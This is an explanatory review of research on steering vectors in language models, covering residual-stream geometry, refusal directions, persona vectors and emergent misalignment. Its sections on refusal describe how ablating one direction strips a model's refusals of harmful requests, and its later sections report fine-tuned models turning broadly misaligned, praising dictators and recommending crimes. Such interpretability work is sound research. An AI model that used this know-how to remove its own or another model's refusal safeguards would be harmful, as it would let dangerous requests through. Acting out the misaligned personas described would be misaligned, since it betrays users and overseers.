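# Steering directions in transformer residual streams: their geometry and how many of them shape behaviour

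## The residual stream, steering vectors and what counting directions means

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs, so that its output changes in a chosen way, such as becoming more formal or less flattering. The model's weights don't change. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, trace the method to Turner and colleagues, who computed such a vector from one pair of contrasting prompts in 2023, and to Rimsky and colleagues, who averaged over many prompts in 2024. Researchers still usually compute steering vectors by averaging.

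A single vector is often enough to bring out a behaviour, which suggests that the model represents the behaviour as one direction in its internal space. From later experiments, however, some researchers report cones of directions that control the same behaviour, others report hundreds of dissimilar vectors with the same effect, and others find that the natural path from one behaviour to another is curved. These researchers do not always count the same thing, so the terms need defining before the evidence is discussed.

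### How layers add to the residual stream

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Almost all current models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector of d numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that recurs in this literature, d is 3,584; in Llama 3.1 8B it is 4,096. The vector then goes through a few dozen layers, and each layer computes two things from it and adds both to it. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, write the two steps, leaving out some normalisation, as

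x̃ = x + Attn(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attn stands for attention, the operation that brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on one token's vector at a time. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. The running vector is the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation, written h from here on.

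Since layers add and never overwrite, a vector that a researcher puts into the sum stays in the sum. Suppose she adds αv after some layer, where v is the steering vector and α its strength. Just before the final normalisation the stream then equals, in the notation of Taimeskhanov and colleagues,

h + αv + R(α)

where h is the activation at the steered layer and R(α) is everything the later layers contribute. R depends on α because those layers now compute from a shifted input. The addition usually happens again at every new token, so that, as *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, steering acts as a persistent bias on the whole response.

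Because the residual stream is a sum, a vector added to it reaches the later layers, but this doesn't determine what the vector does there. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on a Columbia University website, makes this point against a common argument for steering. The MLP and the normalisation are non-linear, and attention draws on other tokens, so adding v changes the output of every later layer in a way that no simple function of v describes. The note concludes that steering has to be justified by its experimental results, not by the architecture.

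One such experiment tests whether the copy of v in the sum matters. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers between had computed. In all fourteen cases the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. So for most of the network's depth, what the layers had computed from the vector could not sustain the effect without the vector itself.

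Measurements disagree on whether the disturbance grows or shrinks as it passes through later layers. *One Model, Many Minds* (2026) reports that the angle between steered and unsteered activations widened from about 12° at the steered layer to over 40° at the last. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), the steered activation instead drifted back towards the unsteered one, and its extra component along v decayed exponentially, which can only happen if later layers add something that points against v. The models and vectors differ, and neither result can serve as a general rule. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that by the time a shift from an early layer reaches a later one, it is nearly perpendicular to the steering vector trained for that later layer. A behaviour can therefore have different directions at different depths, so a count of directions needs to specify the layer.

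### Computing and applying a vector

The difference-in-means vector comes from two sets of prompts or responses, a set P that shows the behaviour and a set N that does not:

v = (average of h over P) − (average of h over N)

Researchers record h either at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, or as an average over the tokens of its response. They then use v in one of two ways. Additive steering replaces h by

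h + αv

and directional ablation replaces it by

h − (v̂ · h) v̂

where v̂ is v divided by its own length and the dot stands for the inner product. Ablation removes whatever component the activation has along v and leaves the rest. Wollschläger and colleagues follow common practice in adding or subtracting at one layer and ablating at all of them.

An example with d = 3 shows the difference. Suppose the two prompts in P give activations (3, 2, 3) and (3, 0, 1), which average to (3, 1, 2). Suppose the two in N give (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), which average to (1, 0, 0). Then v = (2, 1, 2). Its length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so v̂ = (⅔, ⅓, ⅔).

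A new prompt now produces h = (3, 1, 1), whose component along v is v̂ · h = (6 + 1 + 2)/3 = 3. Additive steering with α = 0.5 gives (4, 1.5, 2), whose component along v is 4.5. Ablation subtracts 3v̂ = (2, 1, 2) and leaves (1, 0, −1), whose component along v is 0. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, here raising its component by 1.5, while ablation always sets the component to 0. An activation from another prompt with a component of 1 would therefore end at 2.5 after addition and at 0 after ablation.

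The average doesn't show how much the individual prompts vary. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) compare the size of v with this variation by dividing the squared length of v by the total variance within the two groups. In the example, the variances are 2 and 1, so the ratio is 9/3 = 3. Across six models and 38 datasets, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the vector steered. They also built artificial activations around a known true direction, where the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely v matched that direction. A weak steering vector may therefore be a poor estimate of a good direction. Their evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge, and comes from multiple-choice questions.

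The difference-in-means vector also misses differences in spread. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* that two groups can have the same average along a direction but differ in their spread.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

The formulas don't specify the layer or α, and researchers mostly find both by trial. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes a sweep on a model that plays a human user, covering layers 1 to 31 at three strengths, with 100 requests for each combination. The effect peaked at layers 11 to 13, where the largest strength worked best. From layer 16 on, the largest strength often did no better than the smallest.

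The best layer also changes with the behaviour, so Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, treat layer and strength as one search problem, with a budget of 50 trials. They argue that many concepts which seem to lack a good single direction do have one, and that earlier experiments missed it because they fixed the layer in advance. To shorten the search, they try only the 15 layers where the difference vectors of individual prompt pairs are most closely aligned. This cut the trials needed to reach 95% of the best score by 39.8% on average. *TopoSteer* (2026) ranks layers without any trials, using the geometry of the activations that already went into the vector. If Robertson and colleagues are right, the failure of one vector at one layer is weak evidence that a behaviour needs several directions.

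Strengths are hard to compare across papers because α multiplies different things. Some researchers multiply the raw vector, as in the example, where α = 0.5 meant a push of length 1.5. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, first scale the vector to length 1, then use strengths of 2.5, 5 and 7.5. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) sets the length of the push to a chosen multiple of the average activation length.

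As α grows, the behaviour becomes more frequent and the text eventually becomes incoherent. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive this pattern for a simplified model and check it on eleven real ones. Most individual tokens related to the target become more likely up to some strength, then less likely as the probability concentrates on a handful of tokens. Near zero, the model's error in predicting ordinary text grows with α², so even weak steering increases the error, but only slightly. At extreme strengths, the normalisation before the output leaves only the direction of v, and the prediction no longer depends on the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues advise finding the strength at which the output degenerates and searching below it for the strongest effect with an acceptable loss of quality.

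Steering can work at strengths far outside the range of the model's own activity. Shih and colleagues compared a steering vector with the change at the same place when the prompt itself calls for the task. The steering vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When they shrank it to natural size, it kept less than 2% of the effect of copying the natural activations into all the remaining layers. They tested only one task per model, at a layer chosen because steering worked well there. Even so, the result is a reason to distinguish the claim that pushing along v changes the behaviour from the claim that the model itself uses v to produce it, which the word "direction" tends to conflate.

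### Scoring behaviour

Most recent work uses another language model to judge whether the steered text shows the behaviour. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, steered for 36 writing habits such as a formal tone, rhetorical questions or rhyme, and their procedure is typical. A judge model scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. They try whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, on five questions each. They keep the combination with the highest trait score among those whose coherence averages at least 75, and then search around it in steps of 0.1.

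Researchers score coherence so that they don't mistake a broken model for a well-steered one. On the scale that *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reproduces, 0 means that the text makes no sense, 50 that the model is rambling, and 100 that it clearly understood the question. A false answer can still score 100. Cut-offs vary. Subbiah and colleagues say that earlier work generally used 50, while *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) requires at least 90% of the coherence of an aligned baseline, a well-behaved reference for the steered model. The choice of cut-off can therefore determine whether a vector passes, and so whether one direction is judged to be enough.

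Judges also need checking. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits and compares its judge with a second one on three of them. The two judges produced similar curves of trait score against strength, which is better evidence for the ranking of strengths than for any single score. Researchers can do without a judge on multiple-choice tasks. Bhattarai and Alhanai, for example, plot the logit of the desired answer minus that of the other answer against α and take the slope.

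To compare effects across traits and scales, many authors report Cohen's d, which has nothing to do with the dimension d. It is the difference between two averages in units of their common spread:

Cohen's d = (mean with steering − mean without) / pooled standard deviation

If steering raises the average trait score from 50 to 70 and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20, Cohen's d is 1. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the standard error of d as √((n₁ + n₀)/(n₁n₀) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₀))), where n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the two groups. With 50 responses in each group, the 95% interval around 1 runs from about 0.58 to 1.42. Small samples tend to inflate d, according to *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data-quality measures in medicine. Cohen's d can also be large when the change in score is small. A rise of 4 points gives a d of 2 if the standard deviation is 2.

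### Perpendicular directions in many dimensions

Researchers compare two steering vectors by their cosine similarity, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the worked example, the ablated activation (1, 0, −1) has cosine similarity 0 with v.

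A space of d dimensions has room for at most d directions that are all exactly perpendicular to one another, but a high-dimensional space can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites the mathematical result that the number of directions whose pairwise cosines all stay below a small fixed bound grows exponentially with the dimension. By a standard estimate, about e^(δ²d/4) directions picked at random will probably all have pairwise cosines within δ of zero. For d = 4,096, that is about 28,000 directions when δ = 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ when δ = 0.2.

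Random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. If we take one direction as the first coordinate axis, its cosine with a random unit vector is that vector's first coordinate. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which is 0.58 in three dimensions and 1/64, or about 0.016, in 4,096.

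This gives a baseline for judging published cosines. Nguyen and colleagues built vectors that make a model more likely to mention a hint it has seen in the prompt, one vector for each of four kinds of hint. In their largest model, three of the four had cosines between 0.49 and 0.82 with one another, against 0 ± 0.02 for random directions. These cosines are too large to be chance. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, and three quarters of the squared length of either vector is perpendicular to the other, so researchers could reasonably describe the same pair of vectors as one shared direction or as two distinct ones.

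### Features, and two tools for finding directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that each feature of the input, such as being a question or mentioning dogs, has its own direction in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of these directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the claim in two. Linear representation means that the activation h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m, where each feature has a fixed vector a and a number z for its strength in the text. Linear accessibility means that for each feature there is a vector b such that b · h is close to z. Steering relies on linear representation, and linear detectors rely on linear accessibility. The vectors a and b for a feature can point in different directions, so the best direction for detecting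 a behaviour may be a bad one for causing it.

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to pass five features through two dimensions. When all the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the others. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so an active feature also produces a weak reading for each of its neighbours. This interference is tolerable because two features are rarely active together. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store m features and read each one out linearly. For fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the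 number of dimensions.

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to those already found. It can return at most d axes, and they are always perpendicular, so it cannot list features in superposition one by one. A direction with high variance also doesn't necessarily have much influence on the model. Shih and colleagues trained a model to keep track of a hidden yes-or-no value and found where it stored that value. In one version of the task, they could not flip the value by changing the activation along the leading component alone and had to include the second component as well.

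A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, often many times larger than d. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that such a network might recover the model's feature directions if activations really are sparse sums of many of them. Researchers fix the dictionary's size in advance, so the number of entries doesn't measure how many features the model has. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) works out when the decomposition is unique. If the features occur in enough combinations, any other equally economical dictionary must need at least twice as many entries for some inputs. This doesn't show that trained autoencoders find that decomposition, and Pham and colleagues cite growing evidence that they often do worse than simple linear methods.

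### Four questions in one

One meaning of "How many directions?" is how many features the model stores at a layer. Superposition allows this number to far exceed d. *How much superposition is there?*, a forum post, estimates that a billion concept vectors would fit into 2,048 dimensions if the cosine similarity between nearest neighbours could reach about 0.14. This is an estimate of capacity and doesn't measure how much of it a model uses.

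Counting directions can also mean counting the dimensions that control one behaviour, which is the size of the smallest subspace that suffices to turn the behaviour on and off. This number may be tiny. In the experiment by Shih and colleagues, the hidden value took up one or two dimensions out of 3,584. The number of dimensions can differ from the number of directions. For example, Wollschläger and colleagues define a cone as all the non-negative combinations of a few perpendicular basis vectors, so a cone with three basis vectors has three dimensions but contains infinitely many directions.

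Researchers can also ask how many directions affect the output at all, whatever the behaviour. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures a related quantity by adding random vectors with 1% of the activation's length and recording how far the logits move. Averaging over random vectors shows how sensitive a layer is overall. Counting directions requires measuring the response direction by direction and summarising the result, for instance with the participation ratio.

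Last, the question can be about many behaviours together. Someone with steering vectors for all 53 traits in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* could run a principal component analysis on the vectors to find how few axes account for most of the differences between them.

The four answers can differ within one model. The pentagon stores five features in a plane, so their directions span two dimensions. If later layers use only the horizontal coordinate, the output responds to one direction, and a behaviour that depends on that coordinate has one dimension of control. But any vector in the plane that is not exactly vertical has a horizontal component, so adding it will change the behaviour if it is long enough. A researcher who collected such vectors could report any number of steering directions for the behaviour, including pairs at right angles.

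## The view that one behaviour has one direction

The simplest view is that a single direction controls a behaviour. Researchers who hold this view rely on two tests. If adding a vector along the direction produces the behaviour on prompts that don't normally elicit it, the direction is sufficient for the behaviour. If ablating the direction removes the behaviour on prompts that do normally elicit it, the direction is necessary. A direction that passes both tests is said to mediate the behaviour, meaning that the prompt affects what the model does by changing the activation's component along that direction.

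A correlation between a direction and a behaviour doesn't show that moving activations along the direction will change the behaviour. Suppose a model refuses most questions about weapons. Its activations probably have a direction for weapons, and the component along it will predict refusals well. But if the refusals depend on the apparent intent of the person asking, moving the activation along the weapons direction won't change them.

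The ablation test is the main evidence for this view. In a model with d = 4,096, ablating one direction leaves the other 4,095 dimensions unchanged. If the model spread a behaviour over many directions, removing one should weaken the behaviour only a little. Since any large disturbance can change what a model does, careful researchers repeat both tests with random directions, which should not have the same effect.

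### Refusal in thirteen chat models

The founding result for this view comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers computed difference-in-means vectors from harmful and harmless instructions and selected one. In all 13 models, ablating the model's own direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

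After ablation, most of the models scored about as well as before on tests of general knowledge, science and school arithmetic, which suggests that they don't use the direction for much besides refusal. Accuracy fell consistently only on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Some of its questions concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that chat models refuse, so the loss of refusal may also explain this drop.

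Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Arditi and colleagues tested sufficiency by adding the vector at one layer, but tested necessity by ablating the direction at every layer. Ablating at every layer also removes whatever later layers write along the direction, so the evidence for necessity concerns the whole network rather than one layer. Arditi and colleagues also make no claim about what the direction represents. The name "refusal direction" describes its effect, and the direction might represent harm or danger instead.

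### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach from refusal to character traits, mainly evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). A language model turns a plain-language description of a trait into instructions to show the trait, instructions to show its opposite, and a set of questions. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. A judge model scores the answers, and the researchers discard those that don't follow the instruction. They compute a difference-in-means vector, called the persona vector, from the remaining answers.

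Researchers can then use the vector to measure the trait without reading any text, because the component v̂ · h gives an activation's position along the trait direction. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), for example, compares these measurements with a model's choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games. Chen and colleagues measured the component at the last token of the prompt, before the model had answered, and found a correlation of 0.75 to 0.83 with how strongly the answer showed the trait. Much of this correlation came from differences between types of prompt, however, and it was weaker among prompts of the same type.

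Chen and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) moved a model along each persona vector. This shift correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with the trait's strength after training. With vectors for a different trait, the correlations were 0.34 to 0.86, so part of what a persona vector measures is common to several bad traits. They report that negative traits tend to move together, which makes it harder to argue that each trait has its own direction.

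Persona vectors can be used against an unwanted trait in two ways. Run-time steering subtracts the trait's vector while the model runs, and preventative steering adds it during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the added vector already produces the trait, fine-tuning builds less of it into the weights. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) compares the two methods. Fine-tuning on data that showed a trait raised its frequency from 4–34% to 89–100%. Preventative steering left coherence unchanged but only partly suppressed the trait. Run-time steering pushed the trait below 6% with coherence above 89%, except for hallucination in a Llama model, where coherence fell to 40%. But the run-time figures come from the original models, which had much less of the trait to remove, and each figure is from a single run.

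The result hardest to reconcile with the one-direction view comes from *Persona Vectors* itself. Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective to discourage movement along the trait vector. The model still learned the trait, and they concluded that it had come to represent the trait along other directions. So even if one vector controls a trait in a finished model, training may be able to produce that trait through other directions.

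The addition test also reveals little about many traits because the model already expresses them strongly. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* sorts 53 traits by how they respond to steering. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits started low and rose under steering, 24 were already strong and barely moved, and one didn't respond. In gpt-oss-20b, the counts were 18, 29 and 5. The remaining trait, evil, yielded no vector because the model refused to write the examples. A vector from a fine-tuned variant of the same model did bring out the trait, so a direction existed but the extraction had failed to find it.

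*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found that persona vectors extracted very early in a model's training could steer the finished chat model, though later ones generally worked better. It studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published intermediate versions from its training on general text, and extracted usable vectors after only 0.22% of that training. There would be little reason to expect the same vector to work at different stages of training if persona vectors were only a by-product of the prompts used to extract them.

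This supports the idea that a trait has a lasting representation but fits less well with a single exact direction. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, an angle of more than 70°. The form of the extraction prompts also made little difference to the effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built three versions of the evil vector, one each from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. On the final pretrained model, these raised the trait score by an average of 12.8, 9.9 and 12.2 points respectively, from a baseline of 1.6.

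### One direction for emergent misalignment

The most impressive evidence comes from models that learned the same behaviour from different data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The misaligned models gave bad answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

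*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that these rates shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that fine-tuned models can differ in the kind of misalignment they show. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models appeared easy to retrain to behave well largely because the datasets differed in response length. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore more informative than the absolute rates.

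Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, reduced the phenomenon to a size they could inspect. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights fixed and learn a small correction to them. A rank-1 adapter replaces a weight matrix W by

W + b aᵀ

where a and b are learned vectors. For an input x, the output of the matrix gains the extra term (a · x) b. The researchers attached their adapters to the last matrix of the MLP, whose output goes into the residual stream. Each adapter therefore acts as a steering vector b with a strength, a · x, that varies from token to token. Nine of these adapters were enough to make the model broadly misaligned. Six contributed to misalignment in general, and two only to misalignment on the subject of the training data.

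Soligo and colleagues next computed a difference-in-means vector for misalignment from the activations of one fine-tuned model. Nadaf's detailed review of the experiments gives the main figures. Ablating the direction at every layer cut the share of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, while ablating it only at layer 24, where it came from, cut the share to 4%. Ablating the same direction in two other fine-tuned models, trained on different data and in different ways, removed 90% and 78% of their misalignment. When the researchers computed a separate direction for each model, the cosines between these directions exceeded 0.8 in all but four layers. Adding the direction to the original model, which had never had the harmful training, made it misaligned.

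The transfer shows that the vector reflects something the models have in common, not just an accident of one model's training. All of the models started from the same weights, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether models with different origins would also share it. Nadaf later measured the convergence again on three published fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They scored 0.90 on an index of how far their activations had shifted in the same direction, compared with 0.11 for adapters with random weights.

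Other groups have found related directions using different methods. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used sparse autoencoders to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They found several features for misaligned personas, and a "toxic persona" feature controlled the behaviour most strongly. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, moved a direction between two versions of Qwen2.5-32B that shared only their initial training. It produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, a small but real increase over the rate of about 1.1% for random directions. A persona vector built by Chen's method also produced misalignment, even though it overlapped only modestly with the transplanted direction.

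A steering vector taken from a model before harmful fine-tuning can also work afterwards. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* describes a version of Llama-3.3-70B that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Steering it with an honesty vector from the original model lowered the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the steering method. The steered model also scored higher than the original on a separate honesty test. Restoring honesty removed only about half of the misalignment, so honesty and misalignment overlap but are not controlled by the same direction.

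### A nearly perpendicular adapter with the same effect

Soligo and colleagues also found that a single rank-1 adapter can make the model misaligned. The adapter can write to the residual stream only along its vector b, yet the cosine between b and the misalignment direction was 0.04, an angle of almost 88°. This is a complication because one would expect the two directions to be close.

In a model with d = 5,120, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.014. A cosine of 0.04 is therefore probably more than chance, but it puts only 0.16% of b's squared length along the misalignment direction. Removing that component from the adapter still lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 13%, a drop of nearly a quarter. The rest of the effect developed in later layers. By layer 40, the cosine between the changes that the two vectors caused was 0.42.

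The researchers think that later layers turn what the adapter writes into the misalignment direction, and that the adapter's effect depends on this direction. This interpretation is consistent with a weaker version of the one-direction view, in which different causes of misalignment lead to the same internal state in later layers, but not with the stronger claim that a vector must resemble the misalignment direction to produce misalignment. At the adapter's layer, at least two vectors that produce misalignment are almost perpendicular to each other.

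### Why training finds the general solution

The convergence is puzzling because training on bad medical advice doesn't require a model to become harmful on other subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (ICLR 2026), Soligo and colleagues asked why the model doesn't learn only to give bad medical advice. They first showed that it can. When they added a penalty for changing its predictions on other subjects, the model gave bad medical advice but behaved normally elsewhere. This narrow behaviour also had a linear direction.

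They then compared the two solutions and found that the general one fitted the training data better (it had a lower loss) and that its fit degraded less when they perturbed it. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary text like that used in initial training. These differences help explain why training favours the general solution when there is no penalty.

An independent search is consistent with this. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning-rate schedule during fine-tuning, looking for a run that learned the data equally well but stayed better aligned on other subjects. They tried 29 schedules, according to the conference abstract, and found no such run. The search covered one model and one subject, and it can't rule out solutions that other training methods would reach.

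The training method affects how often misalignment appears. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time if they trained low-rank adapters, but only 0.3% of the time if they updated all the weights. They suggest that the general solution is a shortcut that a model doesn't need if it has enough freedom to learn the narrow task.

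Several fine-tuned models may share a direction because it was the easiest one for training to use, so their convergence doesn't show that the model had no other. The narrow solution is an alternative for part of the behaviour, since bad medical advice has been shown to come from either the general direction or the narrow one.

### What passing both tests establishes

Two perpendicular directions in the same model can each pass both the ablation test and the addition test. In a toy example, an activation has two coordinates, and a behaviour appears whenever their sum exceeds 4. Prompts that bring out the behaviour give (3, 3), and all others give (0, 0). Ablating the horizontal direction turns (3, 3) into (0, 3), and the behaviour stops. Adding 5 along it turns (0, 0) into (5, 0), and the behaviour appears. The vertical direction and the difference-in-means vector (3, 3) also pass both tests.

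The argument that ablating one of many directions should have little effect therefore fails when a behaviour depends on a threshold. Removing one contribution can stop the behaviour if the others don't reach the threshold without it. If the threshold were 2 instead of 4, the horizontal direction would fail the ablation test because the remaining 3 would be enough to produce the behaviour, even though the direction would contribute the same amount to the sum.

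In real models, a direction is often only partly necessary for a behaviour. In one of Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, ablating a model's own misalignment direction reduced misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, which leaves almost half of the behaviour unexplained. Nadaf's results depended on when he intervened. He extracted a small subspace, not a single direction, from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Removing it throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Removing it only after fine-tuning, while the model was writing, eliminated just 36% of the misalignment. The subspace seems to be needed for the behaviour to form, but other mechanisms may sustain it afterwards. However, removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so Nadaf can't rule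 out that he had removed the model's ability to play a bad character at all.

A direction that works at run time can have the opposite effect during training. Drake and Eberstadt steered models away from the misalignment direction while fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in a smaller one. Random vectors of the same length caused no increase. They attribute the increase to training overcompensating for the push.

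The addition test has a different limit, which is that a model can respond to a push along a direction it doesn't normally use, as the oversized task vectors of Shih and colleagues suggest. Nadaf's experiment is stronger on this point than most because he fixed the subspace in advance and included a random control. Adding the subspace to the original model raised misaligned answers step by step from 0% to 45.4%, while at least 98% of responses remained coherent. Adding a random vector of equal length had no effect.

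There is strong evidence that a single direction suffices for refusal in the tested models, but Arditi and colleagues' argument doesn't require that direction to be unique. They describe their work as an existence proof, not a study of the best way to find the direction. Wollschläger and colleagues have since found cones of directions that control refusal, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal. Soligo and colleagues note that for misalignment, too, an effective single direction doesn't rule out a representation with more dimensions.

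## The view that a behaviour occupies a cone or subspace of directions

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of refusal directions in seven open chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and argue that refusal has a richer structure than a single direction. Other researchers have asked what the extra directions represent, and whether controlling refusal takes more than one direction.

### Searching for a direction by its effect

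Researchers who compute a vector by averaging activations learn only afterwards what it does. Wollschläger and colleagues instead started by specifying two properties that a refusal direction r should have. The first, monotonic scaling, is that adding αr makes refusal more likely as α grows. The second, surgical ablation, is that removing r stops the model from refusing requests it would otherwise refuse, without changing its responses to harmless requests.

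They then combined these requirements into a single number, the loss, which a good direction makes small:

L = λ_add L_add + λ_abl L_abl + λ_ret L_ret

L_add is large if the model still answers harmless requests after r is added, and L_abl is large if it still refuses after r is ablated. L_ret measures how much the ablation changes the model's predictions on harmless requests, and the three λ's are weights. The search starts from a random vector and lowers the loss by gradient descent, rescaling the vector to length 1 after each step. The model's own weights stay fixed.

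Ablating the resulting directions controlled refusal about as well as ablating the difference-in-means vector and disturbed the models less. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference-in-means vector lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the new direction lowered it only to 56.7. On average, the drop was about 40% smaller with the new directions. Some of the damage that Arditi and colleagues saw on this test therefore came from their choice of vector rather than from the loss of refusal.

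The search partly depends on the older method. Wollschläger and colleagues generated the target responses for the loss by steering the model with the difference-in-means vector, so every direction they found was optimised to reproduce that vector's effects.

### Concept cones

To search for many directions at once, they looked for N perpendicular vectors b₁, …, b_N of length 1 such that every combination

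r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with all λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

has both refusal properties. These λ's are coefficients, unrelated to the weights in the loss. The set of all such r is a concept cone. With two basis vectors it is a quarter of a plane, and with three it has the shape of the corner of a room. Keeping the basis vectors perpendicular prevents the search from returning nearly the same direction several times.

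The toy model from the previous section shows why the coefficients can't be negative. Its behaviour appears when two coordinates add up to more than 4, and prompts that bring it out give (3, 3). If the two axes are the basis, ablating any direction between them leaves a sum of at most 3, so the behaviour stops. Adding a vector of length 5 along any of these directions to (0, 0) gives a sum of at least 5, so the behaviour appears. Allowing a negative second coefficient would also include the direction of (1, −1). Adding a vector along that direction to (0, 0) leaves the sum at 0, and ablating it from (3, 3) changes nothing, because (3, 3) has no component along it. The axes therefore span the whole plane, but only some directions in the plane control the behaviour.

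At each step of the search, the researchers computed the loss for random directions inside the cone and for the basis vectors, then adjusted the basis and made its vectors orthogonal again. They included the basis vectors because these are the edges of the cone, where control tends to fail first. They then tested each finished cone on 256 random directions from inside it.

They report cones of up to five dimensions in all seven models, but the weakest directions in a cone lost much of their effect as the number of dimensions grew. They tested four sizes of Qwen2.5, and this decline was slower in the larger models. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect dropped markedly at the fifth dimension, and they suspect that this model has no five-dimensional refusal cone. Directions in the larger cones remained better at inducing refusal by addition than at removing it by ablation.

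Geometry accounts for part of the decline. Suppose the part of an activation that lies in the cone's subspace has length ℓ. The squares of its components along N perpendicular basis vectors add up to ℓ², so at least one component is no larger than ℓ/√N. With five dimensions, ablating the corresponding basis vector removes a component no larger than 0.45ℓ. Adding a direction doesn't have this limit, because its effect doesn't depend on how much of that direction the activation already contains.

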